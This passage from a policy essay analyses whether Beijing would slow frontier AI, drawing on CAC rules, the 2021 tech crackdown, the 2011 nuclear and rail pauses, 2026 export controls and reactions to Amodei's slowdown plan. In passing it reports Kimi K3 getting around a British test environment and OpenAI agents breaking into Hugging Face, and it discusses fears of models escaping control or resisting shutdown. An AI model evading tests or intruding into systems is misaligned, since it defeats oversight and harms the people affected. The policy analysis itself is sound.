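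For most of those 24 weeks, the CAC was still writing the rules. It published a draft on 11 April, and the final version had been in force for 16 days when Ernie Bot opened. Baidu may have needed some of the time to improve its product, so regulation probably doesn't explain the whole wait. Still, several competing companies had strong commercial reasons to launch first, and all of them held back until the CAC was ready. The government could hold back its leading AI companies even before its new rules were in force, which shows that it has considerable power over releases.

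Baidu kept developing the chatbot's underlying model during the wait. In June it announced Ernie 3.5, a stronger version, two months before the general public could use the chatbot.

The CAC also dropped a proposed rule that would have slowed training. The April draft required all training data to comply with the government's information controls and reflect core socialist values. The Star reports that this would have set Chinese companies back by months, because their models, like foreign ones, were trained on a wider internet full of material that China censors. In the final version, the information controls applied only to model output that the general public could see.

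The wording on data quality changed as well, according to *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding. The April draft required developers to "ensure" that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, while the July version only required them to take effective measures to improve it. The CAC also replaced the draft's specific fines with references to penalties in existing laws. When TC260 later drafted its security standard, it first included a blacklist of data sources and then removed it.

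This is the closest China's AI regulators are known to have come to slowing training, and they backed down even though the issue was political content, the subject they care about most. They therefore seem less likely to slow training over a danger they consider remote. But Chinese models were well behind American ones in 2023, and a delay of several months would have done China more harm then than it might now.

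### What the CAC punishes

In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. On 20 June it announced that it had so far dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, removed over 960,000 items of illegal or harmful information, and acted against more than 3,700 accounts.

The CAC did not break these totals down by type of risk, so outsiders can't calculate what share concerned content. But its instructions for the first stage of the campaign give a good idea of what it was targeting. Officials were to look for chatbots that had skipped the filing process, tools that undressed people in photographs or cloned their voices without consent, and tutorials for making such tools. They were also to look for poorly managed training data, weak content filters and missing labels. Approved products could also be targeted, for example for writing medical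 prescriptions or luring people into investments.

People were already suffering these harms, and a regulator should deal with them. None of them involves a model that resists shutdown or could help someone make a weapon, and no Chinese regulator is publicly known to have penalised or held back a model for either reason. The penalties have also been light compared with the antitrust and data fines of 2020 to 2022.

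Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The Star that Alibaba and OpenAI face quite different legal requirements for testing before release. California's AI law requires developers to plan for a system that escapes human control or causes many deaths. Chinese rules, Singer said, focus more on information control and data protection.

Even so, the rules are a burden. When Zhipu filed to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the cost of complying with six or more AI regulations and admitted it could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant. Chinese developers already do more to satisfy their government before a launch than most American developers do, but that work addresses risks other than loss of control.

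### Companion chatbots, agents and cars

The rules on companion chatbots are the best recent case of the CAC restricting a product that Chinese companies wanted to sell. Under the December 2025 draft, companies could not design chatbots to replace social interaction, and they would have to build emotional profiles of users so that they could step in if a user seemed likely to self-harm. The draft also revived the 2023 idea that developers should train their chatbots only on data that reflects core socialist values.

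Companies had two main objections. Existing standards let a chatbot provider train on people's conversations by default, as long as users could reach the off switch within four clicks. The draft's consent rule would have ended training by default. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm whose commentary ChinAI translated, doubted that many people would agree if the request popped up when they opened the app, and predicted that AI companies would collectively raise concerns. Ding expected the CAC to weaken the article on training data because it would be hard to enforce.

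Ding argues more broadly that Chinese companies do resist their government. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, reportedly refused to give customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme. Alice Zhu, a Hong Kong lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told The Star that some influential companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies. A limit on training would threaten these companies far more than a consent form, so Beijing should expect them to lobby much harder against it. Any lobbying over the companion chatbot rules could at most have changed their terms, since the final rules took effect within seven months of the draft.

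The May 2026 guidelines on agents deal more directly with loss of control, but the CAC and its partner agencies listed "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. Given the other risks on that list, the phrase probably refers more to an agent that deletes the wrong files or spends someone's money than to one that escapes its developers, though the same controls would be useful against both.

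China's treatment of self-driving cars better supports the view that it would slow down after an accident. Chinese carmakers had expected the government to approve some autonomous driving systems in 2025 and had begun preparing to mass-produce cars equipped for them. Then in March a crash killed three university students in a Xiaomi car that was using its assisted-driving mode, and regulators slowed the approvals. They did so even though China wants to dominate the industry and was testing and deploying driverless cars more aggressively than any other country.

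The comparison is imperfect because everyone could see what had happened in the crash, and regulators could respond by withholding approval for a product. A dangerous model might cause harm inside a laboratory, where no approval is necessary. Still, the episode suggests that the government's tolerance for risk depends heavily on whether anyone has died.

### What became of the plan to limit foreign access

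On 7 July 2026, Reuters first reported talks on limiting overseas access to China's strongest models. The talks also covered models that companies had not yet released, according to a later Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was leading consultations with AI and chip companies on tighter export controls, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

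Observers disagreed about Beijing's motive. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) argued that Beijing had watched Washington work with American companies to control the release of dangerous tools such as Anthropic's Mythos, and wanted a similar power. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, also saw growing concern about what Chinese models could do in a cyberattack. The Financial Times put more weight on commercial rivalry, with a headline, as listed by the Hoover Institution, about stopping the West from acquiring China's advanced technologies and "star start-ups". A report in May also pointed to commercial rivalry. It said that people doing strategically important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas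 Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) relayed this story from Bloomberg but could not verify it.

The laboratories' leaders told Graylin in July that they felt no government pressure to stop publishing weights. Graylin and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the companies did not yet know about the policy, the government had not agreed on it, or the restriction would be narrower than a general move to closed models.

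The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October turned out to be narrower. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, describes how the controls would work, relying on a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Companies would be barred from exporting large models trained on what the state classes as "core data" and agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. They would face restrictions on exporting large models trained on "important data".

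The draft also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. The Biden administration chose the same compute figure in 2023 to decide which American developers had to report their training runs. A government that wants to limit frontier training first has to define it, and the Chinese ministries have now proposed a definition, though so far they have used it only to decide what may leave the country.

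The controls have generous exemptions. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a paid connection to the company's servers, which is how Chinese developers earn much of their money abroad. The ministries promised simpler licensing for open-source releases and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas. The controls do not cover technology that is already public, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), so the ministries would not try to recall weights people have downloaded.

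One part of the draft does concern dangerous capabilities. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse of AI, including systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Under the draft, companies could not export technology for generating malicious code and would face restrictions on tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). This is the clearest sign in the enforcement record that Chinese officials will restrict a model because of what it can do. But the rule would limit exports, so a company could still build the same system and use it in China.

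Companies had to begin registering certain transfers on the day the draft appeared, without waiting for the final list. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and won approval for global use of their models, according to the CCTV-affiliated account cited in AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). The approvals therefore took at most six days. MiniMax's approval covered some unreleased models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Officials probably could not have tested those models thoroughly in that time unless they had started well before the draft appeared.

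The new procedure may even speed up some releases. The founder of a Chinese start-up told 财联社 that smaller companies had been cautious abroad because they had to guess what the government would accept, and that they now had an example to follow.

In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the outflow of open models, but is not doing so. That seems right. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December.

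### Training, and the silence over Kimi K3

The closest thing to an official restraint on training came from industrial policy. In late 2025 the government told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*. Regulators ordered centres less than 30% complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Graylin's contacts in Shanghai described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and adapting a model to them takes engineers' time. Beijing was evidently willing to make some AI computing slower and more expensive for the sake of self-sufficiency.

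It did not slow the leading laboratories much, because they still train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia chips that they access through partners outside China. Officials therefore could not enforce a future limit on training just by inspecting data centres in China. They would also have to make companies report what they train abroad.

When Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the British test environment in August 2026, Chinese regulators had a chance to show that they cared about loss of control. There is no public sign that any of them responded, whether by questioning Moonshot, ordering new tests or commenting on the result.

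Chinese officials had noticed the model. American officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation, and threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation. In its statement, translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry also argued that distillation is common in both China and the United States. The government spoke publicly about Kimi K3 when a Chinese company's commercial interests were at stake.

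Beijing's silence about the British test has innocent explanations. Officials may have contacted Moonshot privately, or may have distrusted a foreign government's finding about a Chinese product. By August people could already download the model's weights, so banning the chatbot would not have made them unavailable. No Chinese rule clearly required anyone to act. The silence is therefore modest evidence that Chinese regulators don't yet see the kind of behaviour found in the test as their responsibility. It would be much stronger evidence if they had ignored a rule requiring them to investigate.

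### A working gate and what passes through it

This record supports people who expect China to join a slowdown. It suggests that Chinese companies would obey government limits on AI, which is what skeptics of such limits usually doubt. Chinese companies waited months to release their first chatbots, and the largest developers routinely submit their products for inspection. The CAC already has staff who examine models, a standard with pass marks and a public list of approved services. It could use this system to hold back a model that deceives its testers. TC260 could write questions and a pass mark for deception, and the CAC could apply them at the next filing.

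Sceptics can reply that the CAC has had this option for years. TC260 named deception and self-replication as long-term risks in February 2024, in the same document that set pass marks for political content. If officials believed the danger was close, they would probably have turned the warning into a test by now. Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University, told The Star that China does not want strict rules, "especially hard law", to weaken companies' incentive to innovate. Kristy Loke, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, describes similar State Council guidance that regulators should identify emerging risks and promptly issue narrow prohibitions, without deterring companies that act in good faith.

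The sceptics have the stronger case about policy up to now. But that policy reflects a choice, which the leadership could change fairly quickly, whereas an inability to control companies would take years to fix. Beijing would have to do more to limit training, because the approval system applies only when a company wants to offer its AI to the public.

In July, Kendra Schaefer predicted in the DigiChina collection that China would introduce more testing and stricter release rules in the immediate future. Less than five months later, that forecast has been about half right. The October draft sets a stricter rule for release, at least abroad, and applies to the most capable models in particular. There is much less evidence of more testing. In September, an official at the CAC's technical support centre was still describing the lack of regular professional testing for weak safety guardrails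 as an urgent gap, and the export registrations went through too quickly to have filled it.

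## What the 2021 technology crackdown does and does not predict

China has no record of stopping a training run, so people who want to know whether it could usually cite the 2021 technology crackdown. Within two years, the government blocked what would have been the largest share sale in history, outlawed most for-profit school tutoring and drove the country's biggest ride-hailing company off the New York Stock Exchange. It could presumably also tell a handful of AI laboratories to stop training larger models, but it is less clear that its reasons for acting in 2021 would ever apply to them.

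### From Ant Group to Didi

Ant Group, the payments and lending affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, was due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and hoped to raise about $34 billion. *China's markets welcome homegrown tech* (McGregor, 2020) put its expected value at roughly $310 billion, more than any of China's four major state-owned banks. Regulators had approved the share sale by 21 October. On 24 October Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, criticised the "outdated supervision" of finance in a speech in Shanghai, according to *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech* (Elegant and Chandler, 2020). On 3 November the Shanghai exchange announced that Ant no longer met the requirements for listing, and Ant withdrew its Hong Kong listing too. According to *How we got here* (Axios, 2020), China-watchers attributed the decision mainly to the politics around Ma's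 speech.

The competition regulator began investigating Alibaba itself in late December. On 10 April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. Caixin Global (2021) reported that the fine was three times China's previous antitrust record. Alibaba could afford the fine, which was about 12% of a year's net income, according to Bloomberg's *China fines Alibaba record US$2.8B after monopoly probe* (2021).

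The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in mid-2021. Sources told Reuters that Chinese officials had urged it to wait. On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of Didi and later ordered app stores to remove the company's app. Didi left the New York exchange within a year. In July 2022 the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) gives the penalty decision in English.

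Tutoring companies suffered most. On 24 July 2021 the State Council ordered companies that taught core subjects up to ninth grade to become non-profits, and barred them from raising capital, listing shares or teaching at weekends or during holidays (Lau, *Pivot or else*, 2021). New Oriental, the largest of them, laid off 60,000 people and lost 80% of its revenue, according to ABC 17 News' *Top Chinese education company laid off 60,000 people after Beijing’s crackdown*. Five weeks later, another regulator told gaming companies to let under-18s play only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, for one hour a day, down from 90 minutes every day (DW, *China pulls the plug on under-18 gamers*, 2021).

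The Hong Kong shares of Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com lost about $1.1 trillion in value between the Ant decision and July 2023, according to Inquirer's *Beijing’s regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech* (2023). The crackdown did not cause all of the loss. Jeanny Yu of Bloomberg wrote in March 2022 that investors were also worried about weak revenue growth and a slowing economy.

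The government began to relent in March 2022. Hong Kong's index of large mainland companies had fallen 24% in two weeks, amid the war in Ukraine and new COVID outbreaks, according to Asia Society's *ASPI Note*. On 16 March a State Council committee promised to complete the "rectification" of the big platforms as soon as possible. Fortune's *Beijing’s pledge to ‘boost the economy’ acknowledged investors’ top concerns* (2022) interpreted the committee's statement as an acknowledgement that officials had paid too little attention to the combined effect of their policies on markets and growth. The Politburo and Vice-Premier Liu He offered similar reassurance in April and May, though ChinaFile found the language too vague to show what would change. Regulators still fined Didi in July. A year later the central bank fined Ant nearly $1 billion and said that platform companies had fixed most of the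 main problems in their financial businesses. Beijing had promised relief 16 months after the Ant decision and taken 32 months to close the campaign.

### How much notice the companies had

The campaign's best-known slogan was "the disorderly expansion of capital" (资本无序扩张). The Politburo first used it at a meeting on 11 December 2020, more than five weeks after regulators halted Ant's listing, so the slogan gave Ant no warning. Bloomberg searched nine years of Xi's speeches and meetings and found the exact phrase in only five documents, none earlier than that Politburo meeting.

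The big internet companies did have a warning. When the Politburo called for "reinforcing anti-monopoly" efforts and preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital", the newsletter Pekingnology immediately called the wording unprecedented for such a senior body and took it to be about those companies (*Politburo meeting calls for "reinforcing anti-monopoly"*). A week later, the leadership's annual economic conference made this one of eight key tasks for 2021, according to China Policy's *disorderly expansion of capital*. But nobody could have worked out from the slogan that tutoring would be next. State agencies and researchers used it to explain the tutoring ban afterward, and the Taipei Times (2022) recalled that investors had struggled all year to predict which industry would follow.

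More specific warnings gave better notice.

| Target | Earlier warning | Action | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | New limits on how lenders fund consumer loans, 16 September 2020 | Halt to the listing, 3 November 2020 | 7 weeks |
| Alibaba | Draft antitrust rules for the online economy, November 2020 | Fine, 10 April 2021 | About 5 months |
| Didi | Private advice to delay its listing | Cybersecurity review, 2 July 2021 | Private only |
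| Tutoring companies | Criticism of the industry by Xi, 6 March 2021 | Ban on profit-making, 24 July 2021 | 20 weeks |

The tutoring companies' case is the most instructive because Xi himself gave the warning. In March he called disorder in the industry "a stubborn malady", according to Caixin Global's *China Tightens Supervision of After-School Tutoring Sector* (2021). In May a reform commission that he chaired called for a "double reduction" in the burden of schoolwork and tutoring, and in June regulators fined 15 companies for false advertising and pricing fraud. Investors correctly guessed that policy would tighten. Prices in Class Central's *End of an Era as China Puts an End to For-Profit Tutoring* show New Oriental's shares falling by two-thirds between mid-February and 22 July, before the ban. But the shares lost more than half of their remaining value the next day, and a Morningstar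 analyst wrote that the market had not anticipated such severe rules.

The public complaints about tutoring concerned tired children, unqualified teachers and misleading advertisements, and hardly implied that Beijing would abolish the business. The tutoring case complicates the evidence from other Chinese regulations, which suggests that official language mostly predicts the measures it names. The lack of any official call to slow AI is therefore weaker evidence against a slowdown than it looks.

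A more recent slogan did come before government action. In July 2024 the Politburo told industries to regulate themselves to prevent "involutionary" competition, in which companies ruin one another with price cuts and similar tactics. By December the leadership was calling for "comprehensive rectification" of local governments and companies, according to China Leadership Monitor. In both this case and 2020, the annual economic conference turned a phrase into a task for the bureaucracy. Xi has used the term "loss of control" at a Politburo study session, but such sessions are lectures and don't assign tasks. If the economic conference, which normally meets in December, listed preventing loss of control of AI among the tasks for 2027, that would be a stronger signal than any of the warnings so far.

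### The case for the precedent

Beijing continued the crackdown for 16 months while its most successful private companies lost much of their value. It also moved quickly. Alibaba received the regulator's formal objections on 6 April 2021 and its fine four days later, after giving up its right to comment, defend itself or ask for a hearing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. The company said it accepted the penalty "with sincerity". Regulators then summoned 34 technology companies and urged them to bring their practices into line.

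The law behind the fine had been in force since 2008, but officials had never before used it against a leading technology company (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021). In *Disorderly Expansion of Capital*, translated by CSIS, researchers at the State Council's own think tank wrote that regulators had rarely taken targeted measures before the last quarter of 2020, and that many departments then issued measures at once, in a "temporary" and "emergency" manner. Today's lack of penalties for dangerous AI capabilities is therefore a poor guide to what regulators would do if the leadership told them to act.

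Ant's case is the closest to the problem of losing control of AI. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who wrote *High Wire*, a book about the crackdown, told The Wire China in 2024 that the central bank had been tightening its rules for companies like Ant since 2018. Two smaller private financial groups, Anbang and Tomorrow, had already failed, and officials feared that Ant would be the next bubble and that they would have to rescue it. On this account, they inferred a large danger from smaller failures and acted before it materialised, which is what supporters of an AI slowdown want governments to do. The timing fits this account less well, because the central bank had the same worries in October, when other regulators approved the sale, and the halt came only after Ma publicly insulted the regulators.

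The Didi case shows a limit to the state's power. Didi ignored official advice, and the CAC later accused it of "feigning compliance" and evading supervision. The CAC also found that Didi, which millions of people used every day, had been breaking data rules since June 2015, about six years before the review. Beijing was much better at punishing Didi than at noticing what it was doing. Training on rented chips abroad would be even harder to notice than Didi's violations.

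### The case against it

The crackdown's purpose was roughly the opposite of slowing advanced technology. Hofman (2021) argued in *China's crackdown aims to reorient its tech sector* that Beijing wanted to move its technology industry from the consumer internet towards "hard tech" such as semiconductors, new materials and aeronautics. The article quotes Jude Blanchette of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who thought Xi cared little about faster meal deliveries and was happy to see the money go elsewhere. The newsletter Sinocism had suggested this motive in December 2020.

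China's five-year plan, published in spring 2021, would have been a better guide for investors than the slogan, because it listed both platforms and after-school tutoring among the sectors to regulate or restrain. That September, Dan Wang, an economist at Hang Seng Bank China, advised Bloomberg's readers to check the plans for areas where Beijing wanted capital to expand, because nobody considered investment in advanced manufacturing or new energy disorderly. AI is clearly one of those areas, since the government has set national targets for its use.

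The division between consumer platforms and strategic technology has also become less clear. Alibaba, which received the record fine, now makes some of China's leading AI models. In July 2023 the state planning agency praised Alibaba and Tencent for their contributions to innovation. A new campaign against Alibaba could disrupt frontier AI development even if officials' complaint was not about AI.

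Zhang said in Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More…* that the crackdown had produced "few, if any, positive outcomes" and seemed to have strengthened the dominant companies. Officials have since become more careful. The March 2022 meeting ordered agencies to consult the financial regulators before adopting any policy that might affect the capital market. When the gaming regulator published fairly predictable draft rules in December 2023, the market reacted so badly that, in Zhang's view, agencies now have to be extremely cautious. An order to stop training frontier models would be a far greater shock. The Party centre could still issue one, but a single ministry probably wouldn't dare to.

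The losses of 2021 also fell mainly on shareholders and employees. When China closed its tutoring companies, the United States gained nothing that could threaten China. If China alone halted AI training, its leaders would give up ground to their main rival, a loss they did not face in the 2021 crackdown.

### Carnegie's eras and Zhang's cycle

Both cases present the crackdown as a choice Beijing might or might not repeat. The Carnegie Endowment tries to explain when Beijing makes such choices. It argues that China's leaders encourage technology as a source of growth when they feel vulnerable, and reassert control when they feel strong. It identifies confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy as the two main influences on AI policy since 2017, and divides the period into four eras.

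| Era | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | High | 8.4% growth in 2021 | Strict control of companies and content |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022 | Looser rules |
| Crossroads, from early 2025 | High after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Unsettled |

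Carnegie writes that economic growth and China's confidence in its technology moved together until 2025, which made policy fairly predictable, and that they now push policy in opposite directions. Its own figures don't fully fit this account. Growth was healthy in the Go-Go Era, but regulation stayed light because China saw itself as behind. That suggests confidence matters more than growth, as does Beijing's record since 2025. Despite a weak economy, it has added rules on labelling, companion chatbots and AI agents, and has drafted export controls for its strongest models. With only four eras to compare, this is weak evidence at most.

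Even if confidence leads to control, it may not lead to a slowdown. According to Carnegie, many in the Party believed during the Crackdown Era that strict rules would not hold back Chinese technology and might even improve it by directing innovation towards strategic uses. They were willing to be strict because they expected to lose little. But a limit on training works only if it holds back the technology, so this kind of confidence gives Beijing no reason to adopt one.

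Zhang attributes the swings to regulators' incentives. Chinese regulators answer to their superiors rather than to voters or strong courts, so they watch for changes in what the leadership wants. While the leadership supports an industry, they avoid acting against it even when competitors complain, as JD.com did about Alibaba. Once the leadership signals a crackdown, each agency tries to prove its loyalty and protect its territory from the others. Companies rarely resist, so little stops the agencies from going too far. The damage to the market then makes everyone cautious again.

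In 2024 Zhang placed AI at the start of this cycle and predicted that regulators were highly unlikely to act aggressively against any large AI company. That forecast has held up so far. But Zhang argues that regulators are holding back because of what they think the leadership wants today, and that this could end abruptly. Analysts may therefore not see enforcement build up gradually before a slowdown.

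Zhang's cycle also suggests that if Beijing did turn against rapid AI development, its first measures might be cruder and more sweeping than anything Dario Amodei asked for. The managed pace he proposed needs officials to measure risk and hold companies to a particular speed. Agencies competing to look strict would find it easier to order everyone to stop.

### Nuclear power and high-speed rail

Beijing spared strategic technology in the 2021 crackdown, which is the strongest argument against treating the crackdown as a precedent for slowing AI. But it had slowed two strategic industries ten years earlier, both after accidents.

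An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. China had the world's most ambitious nuclear building programme at the time. Five days later, its State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear plants, including those where preliminary work had begun, and ordered safety inspections of existing ones. Construction continued on the roughly two dozen reactors already under way.

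The suspension lasted 19 months, until the State Council adopted a nuclear safety plan on 24 October 2012 and let construction resume. It allowed only a few new projects, all on the coast, and required them to meet stricter safety standards. Builders soon started on several delayed reactors, but the next round of new approvals came only in 2015. The programme continued, but the pause contributed to China missing its 2020 target of 58 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. It had about 50 at the end of that year.

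The second accident happened in China on 23 July 2011, when one high-speed train ran into another near the city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people. On 10 August the State Council suspended approvals for new railway projects and ordered safety checks. It also lowered train speeds, from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour on the fastest lines. Approvals resumed during 2012, as the government turned to railway building to support a slowing economy. Trains between Beijing and Shanghai began running at 350 again in September 2017, more than six years after the crash. By the end of that year the network was much larger, at about 25,000 kilometres. The railway ministry's heavy debt and the removal of its minister in a corruption case in February 2011 also contributed to the slowdown.

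These pauses are better precedents for an AI slowdown than the 2021 crackdown. Beijing wanted both industries to grow but delayed them for safety. In each case it held back new projects, let most existing work continue and later resumed expansion. The AI equivalent would be to let companies finish their current training runs but withhold permission for larger ones until they had met new safety standards. The Fukushima case also shows that an accident in another country can be enough to prompt a pause.

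As with self-driving cars, the Chinese government could pause new reactors in 2011 just by withholding an approval that builders already needed, and everyone could see what had gone wrong. Either condition might not hold for a dangerous training run. The reactor pause also gave rivals little to gain. Other countries were reviewing their own reactors, and Germany decided to close all of its plants, so China could wait 19 months without falling behind in anything it considered vital.

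AI has already had a serious accident outside China. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and more than four months later Beijing had not suspended anything. But the break-in didn't kill anyone or force anyone from their home, and it probably frightened far fewer officials than Fukushima did.

### What could set off a halt

The events of 2011 and 2021 leave little doubt that Beijing could halt AI training in China within days or months and later lift the halt. The two readings of its warnings differ on what would lead it to impose a halt.

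If the warnings show a real willingness to slow down, the trigger would be an accident that convinced the Party centre that its safeguards had failed. For example, a model might escape a Chinese laboratory and damage a power grid or a bank, or cause many deaths abroad. The State Council might then suspend new large training runs until it had adopted a safety plan. Fear of losing to the United States would still discourage a suspension, so one would be more likely to happen, and to last, if Washington halted large training runs at the same time.

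If the warnings are mainly about political control, Beijing would act when someone challenged the Party's authority. The head of an AI company might defy regulators, as Ma and Didi did, or people might use a popular chatbot to organise protests over lost jobs. Beijing would probably fine the company, replace its managers or remove the product. Foreign observers could easily mistake this for an AI slowdown, because a famous laboratory would be in trouble and its next release might be late. They would need to check whether the government had restricted the training of more capable models or had only punished the company, which might keep training them under closer supervision.

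A halt to AI training might not last. Beijing eased its pressure on railways in 2012 and on internet companies in 2022 when the economy needed help. If growth were already weak when a halt began, Beijing would have the same reason to lift it from the first day.

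## How Beijing answered the 2026 proposals to slow down

Beijing paused nuclear reactors and railways on its own initiative, but in 2026 it had to respond to Americans who wanted to slow frontier AI and expected China to take part eventually. Its replies are the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether China would join a slowdown, though a poor one, because nobody with the power to bind American companies made China an offer.

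### What the Americans asked for

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed (Willison, 2026). The signatories wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, 2026), but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down or ask anything of China.

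The companies wanted government help because they compete with one another. American developers increasingly agreed that progress might soon have to slow, but no laboratory could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman talked with the White House about building tools that the government could use later.

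Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about alignment from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. The July break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed him, and he feared that a more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

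He wanted each company to give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so they could check training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators whether or not its competitors did. He also asked democratic governments to help companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, since some coordination between competitors raises legal problems.

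Amodei proposed that democracies eventually try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's, and verify that they complied. In the meantime, he wanted Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). These restrictions would cut Chinese laboratories off from their main source of advanced computing power.

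These two plans fit together because Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects could pull ahead and, he fears, use AI to dominate democracies militarily. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls this argument the "China clause". Amodei expected his measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, which would give American companies more room to slow down. A Chinese official could fairly summarise the plan as slowing China first and negotiating with it once it was further behind.

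### The Chinese replies

The state-run Global Times responded within two days with *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which quotes three Chinese specialists. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, called the proposals "hostile" and "groundless", and pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said AI companies gain political importance and higher valuations when people believe their technology will decide the future of civilisation.

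All three attacked Amodei's motives or his restrictions on China. In the published quotations, none argued that slowing down would be wrong in itself.

Some Americans were just as suspicious of Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to list its shares while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Chinese doubts about his motives are therefore not a sign of bad faith.

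A separate Global Times commentary, which circulated on WeChat, accused America's "tech right" of targeting Chinese AI. According to the summary in Stan's article, the Chinese reaction was to call the plan a Cold War script.

On 14 September, Guo Jiakun criticised fear-mongering and "confrontation and vicious competition", and said all parties should work together on AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). In the reported remarks, he did not discuss how fast AI should develop.

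China's commerce ministry was probably not responding to Amodei's essay, although Stan also reports that it called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Global Times dates the ministry's remarks to several days before the essay and describes them as a reply to American accusations about distillation. Without these remarks, the official reply consists mainly of a spokesperson's answers to reporters.

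The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports two outside analysts' differing views of how firm the refusal was. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it sees AI as a core part of its sovereignty. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume, since TC260's new framework also covers autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement. The two views are compatible, because a government can share Amodei's worries and still reject his plan.

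Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, gave an unofficial reply in a blog post that was published on 13 September and went viral. Liu writes low-level code that makes models run efficiently, and expected AI to match that work within six months to a year. But Liu wrote that delaying DeepSeek's training would achieve nothing because other companies' models would develop anyway. American developers give the same reason for not slowing down alone. Liu also did not want Anthropic in particular to control the most advanced AI. The post is only one employee's opinion. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it.

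### Trump's refusal

Trump had rejected a slowdown before Guo spoke. On 13 September he said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan reported. The next day he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Altman had just suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, according to Forlini (2026) in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*.

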